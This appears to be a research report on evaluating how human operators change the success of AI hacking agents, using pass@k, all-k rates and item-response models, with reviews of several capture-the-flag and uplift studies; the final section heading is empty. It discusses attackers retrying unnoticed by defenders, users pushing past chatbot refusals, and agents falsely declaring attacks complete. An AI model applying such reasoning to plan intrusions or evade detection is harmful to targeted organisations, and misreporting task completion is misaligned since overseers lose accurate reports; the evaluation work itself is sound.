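Pass@k fits an attacker who can fail unnoticed, because one success is enough and failures use up only time and money. If the first failure would alert the defenders and end the operation, the single-attempt rate is the relevant figure. The all-k rate fits an attacker who needs several successes without a failure, for example against five similar systems in one organisation where any failure would alert the defenders to the whole attack.

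Most situations are probably somewhere in between. Suppose defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The attacker succeeds on the first attempt with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where they started. The overall chance of success is therefore

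p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

The table compares operator A on an easier target with an operator who raises the rate from 2% to 37.5%.

| Chance that defenders notice a failure | 50% alone | 75% with A | 2% alone | 37.5% with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 97% | 17% | 86% |
| 50% | 67% | 86% | 4% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 2% | 37.5% |

If defenders never notice failures, any success rate above zero eventually leads to success, and the operators only save time and money. When defenders notice one failure in ten, operator A adds 6 points and the other operator adds 69. Operator A is most valuable when defenders notice every failure. If the agent's success rate is zero, the agent alone fails in every row, and an operator who makes success possible is valuable whatever the defenders do.

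The formula assumes that the target stays the same and that attempts are independent. It also ignores successful intrusions that defenders notice afterwards. Published trials rarely measure d, and AISI did not penalise agents for setting off alerts. Erdem gives some indirect evidence. The four models tested first broke into a service about 15 to 30 seconds after starting, so a person watching for the initial scans would have had little time to react. GPT-4o-mini also went through the attack phases in 98 different sequences in 100 runs, which would make repeated attempts harder to recognise by their pattern. Erdem cautions against treating the timing as typical, since the target was deliberately weak and the result depends on the test software.

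### Four models, 100 runs each

Erdem's data include 100 runs per model on one target, enough to estimate both measures directly. Full success means the model compromised all three services on the machine. The values in the table come from applying the unbiased formulas to the published counts.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Pass@5 | All-5 rate | Runs with at least one service compromised |
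|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 99.2% | 7.9% | 69 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 77.1% | 0.1% | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | over 99.9% | 43.6% | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98.6% | 5.1% | 100 |

Three of the four models have a pass@5 above 98%, so an attacker who could retry unnoticed would have little reason to prefer one over another. But their all-5 rates range from 5% to 44%. All four models solve the machine far too often for it to count as never-solved, so any operator gain on it would be in reliability. Pass@5 would show almost none of that gain for Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o-mini. It would show some for qwen, because raising qwen's success rate from 25% to 50% would lift its pass@5 from 77% to about 97%.

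The result also depends on the definition of compromise. GPT-4o-mini fully compromised the machine in 56 of 100 runs but broke into at least one service in all of them. Under that looser definition, its estimated all-5 rate is 100%, compared with 65% for Gemini, which reverses the two models' ranking.

Claude's all-5 rate, the chance that five attempts all succeed, depends almost entirely on how the evaluator counts the 39 runs cut short by a provider outage. Counting them as failures gives 7.9%. The 58 error-free runs all succeeded, which implies a true success rate of at least 95% and an all-5 rate of at least 77%. Pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, is above 99% either way. An operator who only restarted the agent could therefore appear to raise the all-5 rate roughly tenfold.

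The outage hit the second half of Claude's runs harder, so the runs were not independent. On the service where Claude's success fell from 84% to 54%, five independent runs at the overall rate of 69% would all succeed 16% of the time. Five runs from the same half of the experiment would all succeed about 23% of the time on average, and would all fail more than three times as often as independent runs. Clustered faults make the all-k rate of consecutive attempts higher, and their pass@k lower, than if the runs were independent. The shared tool cache could have had a similar effect, but it didn't change how many steps the models took.

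Some of the failures would have been easy to prevent. The qwen model ended 52 of its runs by declaring the attack complete before it had compromised all three services. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 21 runs and used up its 25 steps in another 23. An operator who reminded the agent that services remained might have turned many of the early stops into successes, but a line of code might have done the same. A larger step limit could have prevented some of the other failures.

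The differences between models are less certain than they appear from the counts. Erdem intended to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but Claude ran at 1.0 because of an omitted setting. The cloud models also received only the most recent part of their own history, while qwen received all of it.

### General measures of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of how dependable an agent is. They cover how consistently it behaves from run to run, how well it copes with faults and reworded instructions, whether its confidence matches its results, and how much harm its mistakes cause. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on airline tasks from Yao and colleagues' benchmark, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly across models released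 over 24 months, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

Their measure closest to the all-k rate is outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Outcome consistency would mislead an evaluator of operators. In the ten-target example, its value calculated from the true rates is 0.40 for the agent alone, 0.55 with operator A and 0.03 with operator B. Operator B makes success possible on four targets where the agent alone always failed, but this lowers consistency because the agent no longer gets the same result every time. On Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public leaderboard, one agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another with 78.5%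 accuracy has 0.50. Predictable failure may be welcome in a customer service agent, but in a hacking agent it means only that the target is safe from that agent for now.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides the all-3 rate by the single-attempt rate, and this ratio has a similar problem. In the ten-target example it is 0.25 for the agent alone, 0.56 with A and 0.21 with B, so B again appears to make the agent worse. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the all-k rate itself, or by calculating such ratios only on targets that the agent sometimes compromises on its own.

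It is unclear how far the Princeton findings apply to intrusions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which suggests that a newer agent can be very consistent on a hard target. But so few runs show only, with 95% confidence, that its chance of succeeding in five out of five attempts there is at least 29%.

Pass@k and the all-k rate can miss the help an operator gives by recognising attempts that are likely to fail. The Princeton measures from Rabanser and colleagues include a test of whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. In recent models this ability has generally improved on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on the general assistant tasks. If a failure would expose an attacker, they could use such a signal to abandon bad attempts early, and an experienced operator might provide the same judgement. If the evaluator drops abandoned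 attempts from the data, the operator will seem to have raised the success rate on the target. Those attempts should count as failures in q, with a separate record of whether defenders could have noticed them.

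## Fitting an item-response model to locate the operator's effect

The simple split estimates each target's success rates from that target's own attempts, so it classifies each target on ten or twenty noisy results. Item-response models pool attempts across targets. They come from educational testing, where they use a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty to predict whether the pupil will answer correctly. In a hacking trial, the agent replaces the pupil and the targets replace the questions. The evaluator can then estimate how much the operator adds to the agent's ability and whether that depends on the target's difficulty.

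### Ability, difficulty and a uniform shift

The simplest version, the Rasch model, adds up its effects on the logit scale. The logit of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2, 10% has −2.2, 2% has −3.9 and 0.1% has −6.9. For target j, the model is

logit(p) = θ − b_j

where θ is the agent's ability and b_j is the target's difficulty. If the two are equal, the agent compromises the target half the time. Only the difference between them matters, so the evaluator has to fix the zero of the scale, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero.

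The next step is to add a term for the operator:

logit(q) = θ − b_j + δ

The shift δ multiplies the odds of success on every target by the same factor, e^δ, so a shift of 2 logits multiplies them by 7.4. The table shows the effect of that shift on five targets. The third column gives the number of agent-alone attempts that one attempt with the operator is equivalent to, using the formula from the previous section. The last column gives the chance that, with 20 attempts in each arm, the agent alone never succeeds and the team succeeds at least once.

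| Agent alone | With operator | Agent attempts worth one with the operator | Chance of an apparent ceiling gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 3.1 | 0% |
| 10% | 45% | 5.7 | 12% |
| 2% | 13% | 7.0 | 63% |
| 1% | 7% | 7.2 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.4 | 13% |

On the 2% target, the agent alone fails all 20 attempts with probability 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, and the team succeeds at least once with probability 0.94. Most such targets will therefore look as if only the team can compromise them, although the operator did the same thing there as on the 50% target.

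### Whether the distinction is one of kind or of degree

If an operator shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount on every target, ceiling-raising and reliability-raising are the same effect on targets of different difficulty. Operator A from the ten-target example could be doing this. A raises the success rate on the six easier targets from 50% to 75%, a shift of 1.1 logits. If the agent's true rate on the four harder targets is 0.1%, the same shift raises it to 0.3%, and ten attempts in each arm will very probably all fail. The simple split labels A a pure reliability-raiser, but the data are also consistent with an operator who gives the same shift on all ten targets.

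No single shift fits operator B, who adds nothing where the agent succeeds half the time. Going from 0.1% to 37.5% takes 6.4 logits.

One argument for calling the difference a matter of degree is that, with a uniform shift of δ, one attempt with the operator is equivalent to at most e^δ attempts by the agent alone, however hard the target. At 2 logits the limit is 7.4, so an attacker who can run the agent alone eight times for every run the operator would attend, and who can fail without consequences, does not need the operator on any target. It would then be odd to say that the operator has opened up targets beyond the agent's reach.

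The argument fails if the agent's rate is exactly zero. The logit of zero is minus infinity, and adding a finite shift leaves it there, so the model so far cannot describe an operator who makes such a target solvable. Language models give almost any continuation of a text some probability, so rates of exactly zero probably come mostly from the set-up, such as a missing tool, or from information that only the operator has. A rate of one in a million is a harder case because it is above zero, but no attacker will make a million attempts, and a 2-logit shift only raises it to about seven in a million.

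Ceiling-raising and reliability-raising therefore differ in kind for impossible targets and in degree for possible ones. For possible targets, the useful test is whether the operator's shift grows with difficulty.

### A shift that varies by target

Operators rarely help equally everywhere. The model can allow for this by giving each target its own departure, u_j, from the average shift:

logit(q) = θ − b_j + δ + u_j

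The evaluator estimates the spread of the u_j and their correlation with difficulty. The table gives the team's success rate for three operators, each with a shift of 1 logit on a target that the agent compromises half the time. For every extra logit of difficulty, one operator's shift rises by 0.4, another's stays the same and the third's falls by 0.4.

| Agent alone | Shift grows with difficulty | Uniform shift | Shift shrinks with difficulty |
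|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 10% | 42% | 23% | 11% |
| 2% | 21% | 5% | 1% |

A positive correlation between shift and difficulty means the operator helps most where the agent is weakest, which is the ceiling-raising pattern. A negative correlation means the operator mainly makes an already capable agent more dependable. It can also mean the operator hurts performance on the hardest targets, as in the bottom right cell, where the rate falls from 2% to 1%.

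The earlier example of operator C shows why the scale matters. C raises the success rate on one target from 4% to 24% and on another from 50% to 70%. Both gains are 20 percentage points, but in logits they are 2.0 and 0.8. A target that goes from 12% to 42% gains 1.7 logits, and one that falls from 90% to 70% loses 1.3. C's shift in logits therefore rises steadily with difficulty, whereas the changes in percentage points, from the hardest target to the easiest, are 20, 30, 20 and −20. The shift is infinite for the target that C takes from 0% to 30%, so the evaluator cannot include that target without further assumptions.

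The model must allow the shift to be negative, since people often make AI systems perform worse. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on human-AI collaboration, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 effect sizes. But for the 171 effect sizes that also came with results for the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The average shift relative to the AI alone is probably less negative than that, because the human was the better partner in some of those experiments.

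Calculating each target's difficulty and shift from its raw success rates and then correlating the two lists can produce a spurious positive correlation. Bad luck in the agent-alone attempts makes a target look both harder and more improved, as it does in the simple split. If the targets are equally hard, the operator has no effect and both arms are equally noisy, the two lists will still correlate at about 0.71. The spurious correlation shrinks as the targets' true difficulties vary more. Estimating the difficulties, the shifts and their correlation in one model avoids the problem, because the model includes the noise in each arm.

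### Item-level effects in education research

Education researchers have worked on the same problem with pupils, test questions and teaching programmes. They usually use the explanatory item response model, a logistic regression with one row for each person's answer to each question. According to *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024), which applies the model to antidepressant trials, the model is equivalent to the Rasch model when the analyst treats item difficulties as fixed. In a hacking trial, each attempt is a row and the operator is the treatment.

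An average effect of zero can hide real effects on individual items. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, analysed a literacy programme involving about 8,000 third-graders and found effects on particular questions, although the average effect was null. An operator who helps on hard targets and hinders on easy ones could produce the same pattern.

Variation between items also makes the average less certain. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, warn that ignoring this variation leads to standard errors that are too small. The earlier advice to resample targets as well as attempts was given for the same reason. In an item-response model, the u_j terms account for this variation.

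The most useful result for evaluators is in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* (Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, 2024), which shows that total scores cannot distinguish a programme effect that depends on the pupil's ability from one that depends on the question. In a trial of a reading programme for second-graders, the effect seemed to vary with pupils' scores before the programme, but question-level data showed that this was because the programme had different effects on easy and hard questions.

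Evaluators who compare several agents could make the corresponding mistake. Suppose an operator helps mainly on easy targets, and by the same number of logits for every agent. A strong agent already compromises the easy targets, so its average success rate hardly changes, while a weak agent's rises a lot. Evaluators who saw only the averages would conclude that operators matter less as agents improve. They would see from the success rates per target that the operator's help, measured in logits, depends on the target and not on the agent.

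### Discrimination, an upper limit and impossible targets

The Rasch model treats all targets as equally good at telling strong solvers from weak ones. A common extension gives each target a discrimination, a_j:

logit(p) = a_j × (θ − b_j)

With a high discrimination, a small rise in ability changes the success rate a lot. If an operator adds 1 unit of ability, a target that the agent compromises half the time rises to 62% when the discrimination a_j is 0.5 and to 88% when a_j is 2. An operator with the same effect on ability everywhere can therefore seem to help much more on some targets than on others. A trial with one agent and one operator cannot show whether the operator's effect on ability or the discrimination differs between targets, because it yields two success rates per target and the item-response model needs three parameters to describe them. Running several AI models of different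 strength on the same targets, without operators, gives the extra information.

Another extension puts an upper limit, d, on the success rate:

p = d × (success rate from the basic model)

Testing specialists call d the upper asymptote. It reflects failures unrelated to difficulty, such as the provider outage in Erdem's experiment. An operator who restarts crashed runs raises d, which is a reliability gain even though the name suggests a ceiling.

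Suppose the agent's software hangs in 40% of runs. Without hangs, the agent would compromise an easy target 90% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, but the hangs reduce these rates to 54% and 1.2%. If the operator fixes every hang, the rates return to 90% and 2%, which are shifts of 2.0 and 0.5 logits. A model with no upper limit d would therefore make the operator's skill look greatest on easy targets, even though the operator did the same mechanical job on both. Removing such failures with automatic restarts is better than modeling them, since d is hard to estimate unless some targets are so easy that hardly anything else can cause a failure.

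The last extension allows for structural zeros, targets on which success is impossible for the agent alone. Each target is impossible with some probability, and otherwise follows the basic model. The operator then has two effects, a shift on the possible targets and the share of impossible ones that become possible. This comes closest to the original distinction between reliability-raising and ceiling-raising, but the data are rarely sufficient to fit it. Suppose a target is equally likely to be impossible or to have a success rate of 2%. After 20 failures the probability that it is impossible is 60%, after 59 it is 77%, and after 299 it is over 99%. If the alternative is a rate of 0.1%, even 299 failures raise the probability only to 57%.

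### Targets that nobody has compromised

The model is least informative about targets the agent always fails, which matter most to the ceiling question. For such a target, every increase in the assumed difficulty makes the record of failures more likely, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Software avoids this by using a prior, an assumption that the difficulties follow a known shape, usually a normal distribution, which pulls each estimate towards the others.

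The prior then determines the answer. Suppose the agent has failed all 20 attempts on a target, and the logits of its success rates across targets are centred on −1 (27%). If those logits have a standard deviation of 1.5, the middle estimate of the agent's success rate on this target is about 4%. With a standard deviation of 4, it is about 0.5%. If the team succeeds 13% of the time, the operator's shift is 1.3 logits under the narrower prior and 3.4 under the wider one. The same 20 failures therefore support either a small uniform shift or a large ceiling gain, depending on a standard deviation that the evaluator has to estimate from the other targets or guess.

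A target's features can help the evaluator estimate its difficulty, even if no attempt on it succeeds. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), a study of people working with AI coding agents, fits a model that predicts a person's ability from their behaviour in a session and a task's difficulty from its properties. In a hacking trial, the evaluator could predict difficulty from the number of steps or the estimated time for a human expert. This works only if the features matter as much on unsolved targets as on solved ones.

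Detecting a correlation between shift and difficulty takes many targets. Even if the evaluator knew every target's logits exactly, the correlation would have to exceed 0.63 with ten targets to be significant at the 5% level, 0.44 with 20, 0.28 with 50 and 0.20 with 100. Real estimates are also noisy. With 20 attempts per arm on a target whose success rate rises from 50% to 88%, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.8 logits, so its 95% interval is about 1.6 logits either way. The average shift is much easier to estimate. If the shift is uniform, 20 such targets would reduce its standard error to about 0.2 logits.

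### Fitting the model and checking it

Standard software can fit the model. The Psychometric Society's *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, the outline of a training session, points to a 2024 tutorial by Gilbert that uses the glmer function of lme4, a package for the statistics language R. In that notation, a model for a hacking trial might be

success ~ team + (1 + team | target) + (0 + team | operator)

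"Team" is 1 for an attempt with an operator and 0 for one without, and its coefficient is the average shift. The first bracket gives each target its own baseline and its own shift, and estimates the correlation between them. The second bracket allows some operators to add more than others. In glmer, a target's baseline measures how easy it is, so the correlation has the opposite sign from the one described above, and a negative value points towards ceiling-raising. With few targets, the software sometimes returns a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, which usually means there is too little data to estimate it.

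An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Before the trial, simulate data with the planned numbers of targets, attempts and operators. Do this for an operator with no effect, one with a uniform shift of 2 logits, one who helps only on impossible targets, and one who helps only on targets the agent already compromises sometimes.
2. Run the planned analysis on a few hundred simulated trials of each type and count how often it identifies the right operator. If it often confuses them, add targets or drop the claim.
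3. After the trial, fit models of increasing complexity, starting with no operator effect, then a uniform shift, then a varying shift, and then a varying shift that correlates with difficulty. Compare how well each predicts attempts that were left out of the fitting.
4. Refit the chosen model with difficulty priors half and twice as wide. If the conclusion changes, report that.
5. Simulate new trials from the fitted model and compare them with the real one, especially the number of targets on which only the team succeeded.

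The last step is the most direct test for a ceiling effect. Suppose the trial has 20 targets, five at each of the agent-alone success rates 50%, 10%, 2% and 0.1%, with 20 attempts per arm. An operator who adds a uniform shift of 2 logits will produce about 4.4 apparent ceiling gains on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Four or five observed gains would therefore be consistent with a uniform shift. Nine would be about three standard deviations above that average, and the evaluator should then check whether the shift grows with difficulty or whether the operator made some targets possible that the agent could never compromise alone.

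Step 3 matters because a model that is too simple can get the average wrong as well as miss the variation. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tested an item-response model that assumes everyone gets the same benefit from a treatment. In its simulation, the true average effect was always 2, but the estimates became substantially biased when individual effects varied around it with a standard deviation of 1. According to the paper, such estimates are also likely to stay wrong even with unlimited data if the assumed curve is wrong. Operators vary, so the second bracket in the formula should stay in the model whenever several operators took part. The estimated shift is also worth comparing with the plain difference in average success rates, which does not depend on the curve.

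### Riedl and Weidmann's 667 people

An item-response model of people working with chatbots gives some idea of what operators' shifts might look like. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) fitted one to the results of 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI help. The model gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with the AI, and it controls for question difficulty. The paper reports that GPT-4o raised people's results by 29 percentage points and that the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23.

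The data probably come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), since the two models and the subjects match. *ChatBench* uses 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral scenarios. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, earning $0.10 for each correct answer. In one version of the second phase, they tried each question alone before using the chatbot. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a person, so the data cover all three arms of the trial design described earlier, which few hacking studies do.

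*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports further results from a later version of Riedl and Weidmann's study. Solo and collaborative ability were distinct. A model that separated them scored 50.9 points higher (standard error 10.2) at predicting answers it had not seen than one that did not. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone.

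People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, with an effect of 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01). If that figure is in logits, as is usual in such models, it would raise a 25% chance of a correct answer to 43%. The researchers then estimated each person's gain from AI help separately on AI-solvable and AI-unsolvable questions. People who gained most on the first kind also tended to gain most on the second, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). Adding terms that let a person's benefit depend on the question's difficulty did not improve the predictions, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a constant benefit as small as 16% of the main effect.

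For a hacking trial, this suggests that operators differ mainly in a general ability to steer the agent across targets. If so, an evaluator could rank operators on targets of medium difficulty, where gains are easier to measure, and expect roughly the same ranking on targets the agent never compromises alone. A correlation of 0.80 means that one gain accounts for about 64% of the variation between people in the other, although the interval allows anything from 28% to 92%. The result also suggests that qualifications and solo hacking results are imperfect guides to who will steer an agent well, and that the model needs separate terms for solo hacking skill and steering skill.

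The comparison is limited because Riedl and Weidmann measure how much the AI adds to a person, while an operator's shift is how much a person adds to the agent. A person can gain a lot from an AI and still do worse than the AI alone. In Chang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o in maths, people with the chatbot did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than the chatbot alone. On the AI-unsolvable questions, some of the ceiling gain could come from what people already knew. The AI might also solve some of these questions occasionally, since 50 wrong answers out of 50 are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%.

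Chang and colleagues' data are also evidence against a uniform shift across questions. The accuracy of the AI alone and that of the team on the same question correlated at only 0.45 or 0.46, depending on whether people tried the question first. If people had reproduced the AI's accuracy, sampling noise would have left a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94. A uniform shift would make the relationship nonlinear but not reorder the questions, so it would probably not lower the correlation nearly as far as 0.46. Even a formula that combined the accuracy of people alone with that of the AI alone predicted the team's accuracy with a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

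This is compatible with Riedl and Weidmann's finding, because the two results concern different kinds of variation. Some questions suit teamwork better than others, whoever is answering, while good collaborators keep about the same advantage over poor ones at every level of difficulty. In the glmer formula, the first bracket covers the variation between questions and the second the variation between people. Both studies used short questions with four answer choices, where a guess is right a quarter of the time. An operator who watches an intrusion for hours may need quite different skills, such as noticing that the agent is stuck.

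### Time horizons as an item-response model

METR summarises an AI model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. The 80% horizon is the corresponding length for a success rate of 80%. To find them, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. For a task that takes a human time t, the curve is

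logit(p) = β × (ln h − ln t)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item-response model with β × ln h as the ability and β × ln t as the difficulty. It differs from the Rasch model in taking each task's difficulty from human working time instead of estimating it from the results.

If an operator adds a uniform shift of δ, the 50% horizon changes from h to h × e^(δ/β). The 80% horizon, where the logit equals ln 4, or 1.39, is h × e^(−1.39/β) without the operator, and the shift multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose the agent's horizons are two hours at 50% and 24 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of five implies that β is 0.86, so a shift of 2 logits multiplies both by about 10, to roughly 20 hours and 4 hours.

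An evaluator can therefore read the operator's effect from the 50% and 80% horizons. If both grow by the same factor, the shift is uniform. If the operator helps more on longer tasks, the curve flattens and the 50% horizon grows by a larger factor, which points towards ceiling-raising. If the 80% horizon grows by the larger factor, that points towards reliability-raising. This requires fitting a curve for each arm, and with few tasks the comparison will be uncertain because each horizon has a wide margin of error.

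The method gives a finite difficulty to a target that nobody has compromised, provided that someone can estimate how long it would take a human. For example, AISI estimated 20 hours for The Last Ones. But the method treats all targets of the same length as equally hard. If a missing tool made a one-hour target impossible for the agent, the failure would count as bad luck on an easy task. If an operator then installed the tool, both horizons would appear to lengthen a little, while the per-target results would show the agent going from never compromising that target to almost always compromising it.

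An upper limit on success causes a different error. An agent whose software hangs in 40% of runs never succeeds more than 60% of the time, even on very short tasks, so it has no 80% horizon. The fitted curve will still give one, and it will be far too short. An operator who only restarts the agent will then seem to have made the 80% horizon many times longer.

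## What existing studies show about operators of hacking agents

These methods all need both an agent-alone rate and a team rate for each target, but most published studies report at most one. Lovelace and colleagues and *APT-Agent* compared different systems, and Erdem's agents had no operator. The competition study by Tang and colleagues is an exception, because a person joined the same agent on targets it had already tried alone. But there were only five such targets, and the agent had failed all of them.

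### Five failures and two rescues

Tang and colleagues gave the 17 new challenges of a 24-hour university competition to four agents, each running on three Claude models. The best combination, a proprietary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges alone and two more with its developers' help. Alone, it scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. The two assisted solves raised its score to 5,700, enough for first. Each challenge was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the extra 800 must have come from one easy challenge and one medium one.

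These were ceiling gains only if the agent could not have solved the challenges alone, and three failed solo attempts at each don't establish that. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt fails three times in a row about a third of the time. If it had that chance on each of the five challenges, one more solo attempt at each would solve two or more of them 47% of the time.

The agent's costs make the 30% figure less plausible. It spent about $95 in total. The budgets for the three attempts add up to $18, so five failures come to $90, which leaves about $5 for the 12 challenges it solved. A failed first attempt would have used up $3, and in none of the competition's five categories is that much left over. The agent therefore seems to have solved all 12 at the first attempt, and then failed ten further attempts at the other five, with larger budgets each time. (The paper's separate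 breakdown by difficulty adds up to only $77, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.)

The table shows how well different success rates fit this record, assuming the same rate on all five challenges.

| Agent's chance per attempt | Chance of failing all ten later attempts | Chance that one more solo attempt at each solves two or more | The same with three more attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|
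| 30% | 3% | 47% | 95% |
| 10% | 35% | 8% | 41% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A solo success rate high enough for luck to be a good explanation of the two rescues would make the ten failures unlikely. The five challenges may differ in difficulty, though. If two had a 30% chance of being solved per solo attempt and the other three were out of reach, the ten failures would be unsurprising, but one more solo attempt at each challenge would solve both of the solvable ones only 9% of the time.

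The last column matters because Tang and colleagues do not say how much time or money the developers' sessions used, and a larger budget can improve results a lot without human help. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on offensive security tasks, at a 50% success rate, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million to ten million tokens. If the developers' sessions amounted to three more attempts, a 10% success rate per attempt would explain the two solves fairly well.

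Other results from the competition support the ceiling interpretation. All 12 combinations of agent and model failed to solve the same five challenges, so as many as 36 attempts failed on each. Most of those attempts came from weaker systems and provide little evidence about the best one. Three of the five also went unsolved by human teams, and only one team solved each of the other two.

Tang and colleagues describe only one of the two rescues in detail, the one in which the agent could not start a graphical program. The developers' three interventions were of different kinds: a change of strategy, a repair to the environment (a firewall had blocked a file) and a hint to look at more of the code.

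The repair may have contributed more than it seems. On what appears to be the same challenge, two of the other agents found the final piece of data they needed but failed at the last step because of limits in their environments. Rerunning the agent alone with the file supplied would show how much of the gain came from the repair. The hint and the change of strategy, which came from a person with experience in this type of challenge, are harder to replace.

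The study could detect gains only on challenges the agent had failed, because the developers did not rerun the 12 solved challenges as a team. It would have missed any reliability gain or loss on those 12. Taken at face value, the operators added 2 successes in 17 challenges, or 12 percentage points, all by raising the ceiling. That figure applies to only one model. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the same agent solved three challenges alone, which would have left 14 candidates for a ceiling gain instead of five. The operators had also built the agent, so they presumably knew its behavior better than most attackers would.

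### People with and without AI

Two larger studies measure uplift, the gain that people get from having AI, instead of an operator's gain.

AISI commissioned the first study from RAND, a nonprofit research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work on security challenges with or without AI chatbots between September 2025 and January 2026. The chatbots included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

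These estimates were generally not statistically significant. If the two skill groups were equally large, each had about 39 people per arm, and a difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The gap between 18 and 5 is even less certain. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The speed comparisons also include only people who finished, who may differ between the arms.

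The AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. How often refusals happen probably depends on the user as well as the model. In Tang and colleagues' competition, 91% of the refusals were in the logs of people new to AI.

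In the trial's chatbot arm, people worked with the models, so it estimates a team success rate, which was close to zero on the harder chains. No arm had the models working alone, so we can't tell whether people got more or less out of the models than the models could have achieved without them.

The second study is bigger but not randomised. In November 2025, Hack The Box, which runs an online hacking practice platform, held a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. According to its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 teams that used AI agents with people in the loop and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. On the very easy challenges, the average solve rate was 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams.

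The size of the AI teams' advantage depends on the measure. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did, and these ratios averaged 3.2. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

The first ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.69 among the top 5% of each group, and Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster but not much more capable. The ratio does not support this, because a group that already solves most challenges has little room to multiply its rate. A rise from 6% to 19% is a ratio of 3.2 and a shift of 1.3 logits, while a rise from 50% to 84.5% is a ratio of only 1.69 but a shift of 1.7 logits. AI could therefore be helping the top teams more than the rest.

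The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, the best AI team solved 32, and three challenges went unsolved by any AI team. This is limited evidence that skilled people still have something to add, because it compares the best of 958 teams with the best of 120, and the larger group would tend to have the stronger winner even if the two groups were equally good on average. Teams also chose which group to join, and the AI group may have attracted people who build agents for a living. The proprietary agent in Tang and colleagues' study came from one of NeuroGrid's top-performing teams.

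Reports conflict on whether AI teams solve challenges faster than human teams. Hack The Box compared median solve times and found AI teams 43% faster among all teams that solved a challenge, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower on average across all solving teams, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Both speed findings could be right, because a few very slow teams could raise the average well above the median. Comparing teams with agents working alone could show whether weak operators slow their agents down.

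NeuroGrid has no such arm. The briefing's claim that "Human-AI hybrid models win" rests on a comparison of the hybrids with people only. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* adds, correctly, that neither this benchmark nor the company's later Project Nightfall data supports removing human oversight, but neither dataset measures what the oversight contributes. The people may have rescued many attempts, or the agents might have done equally well without them.

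### A ceiling that disappeared

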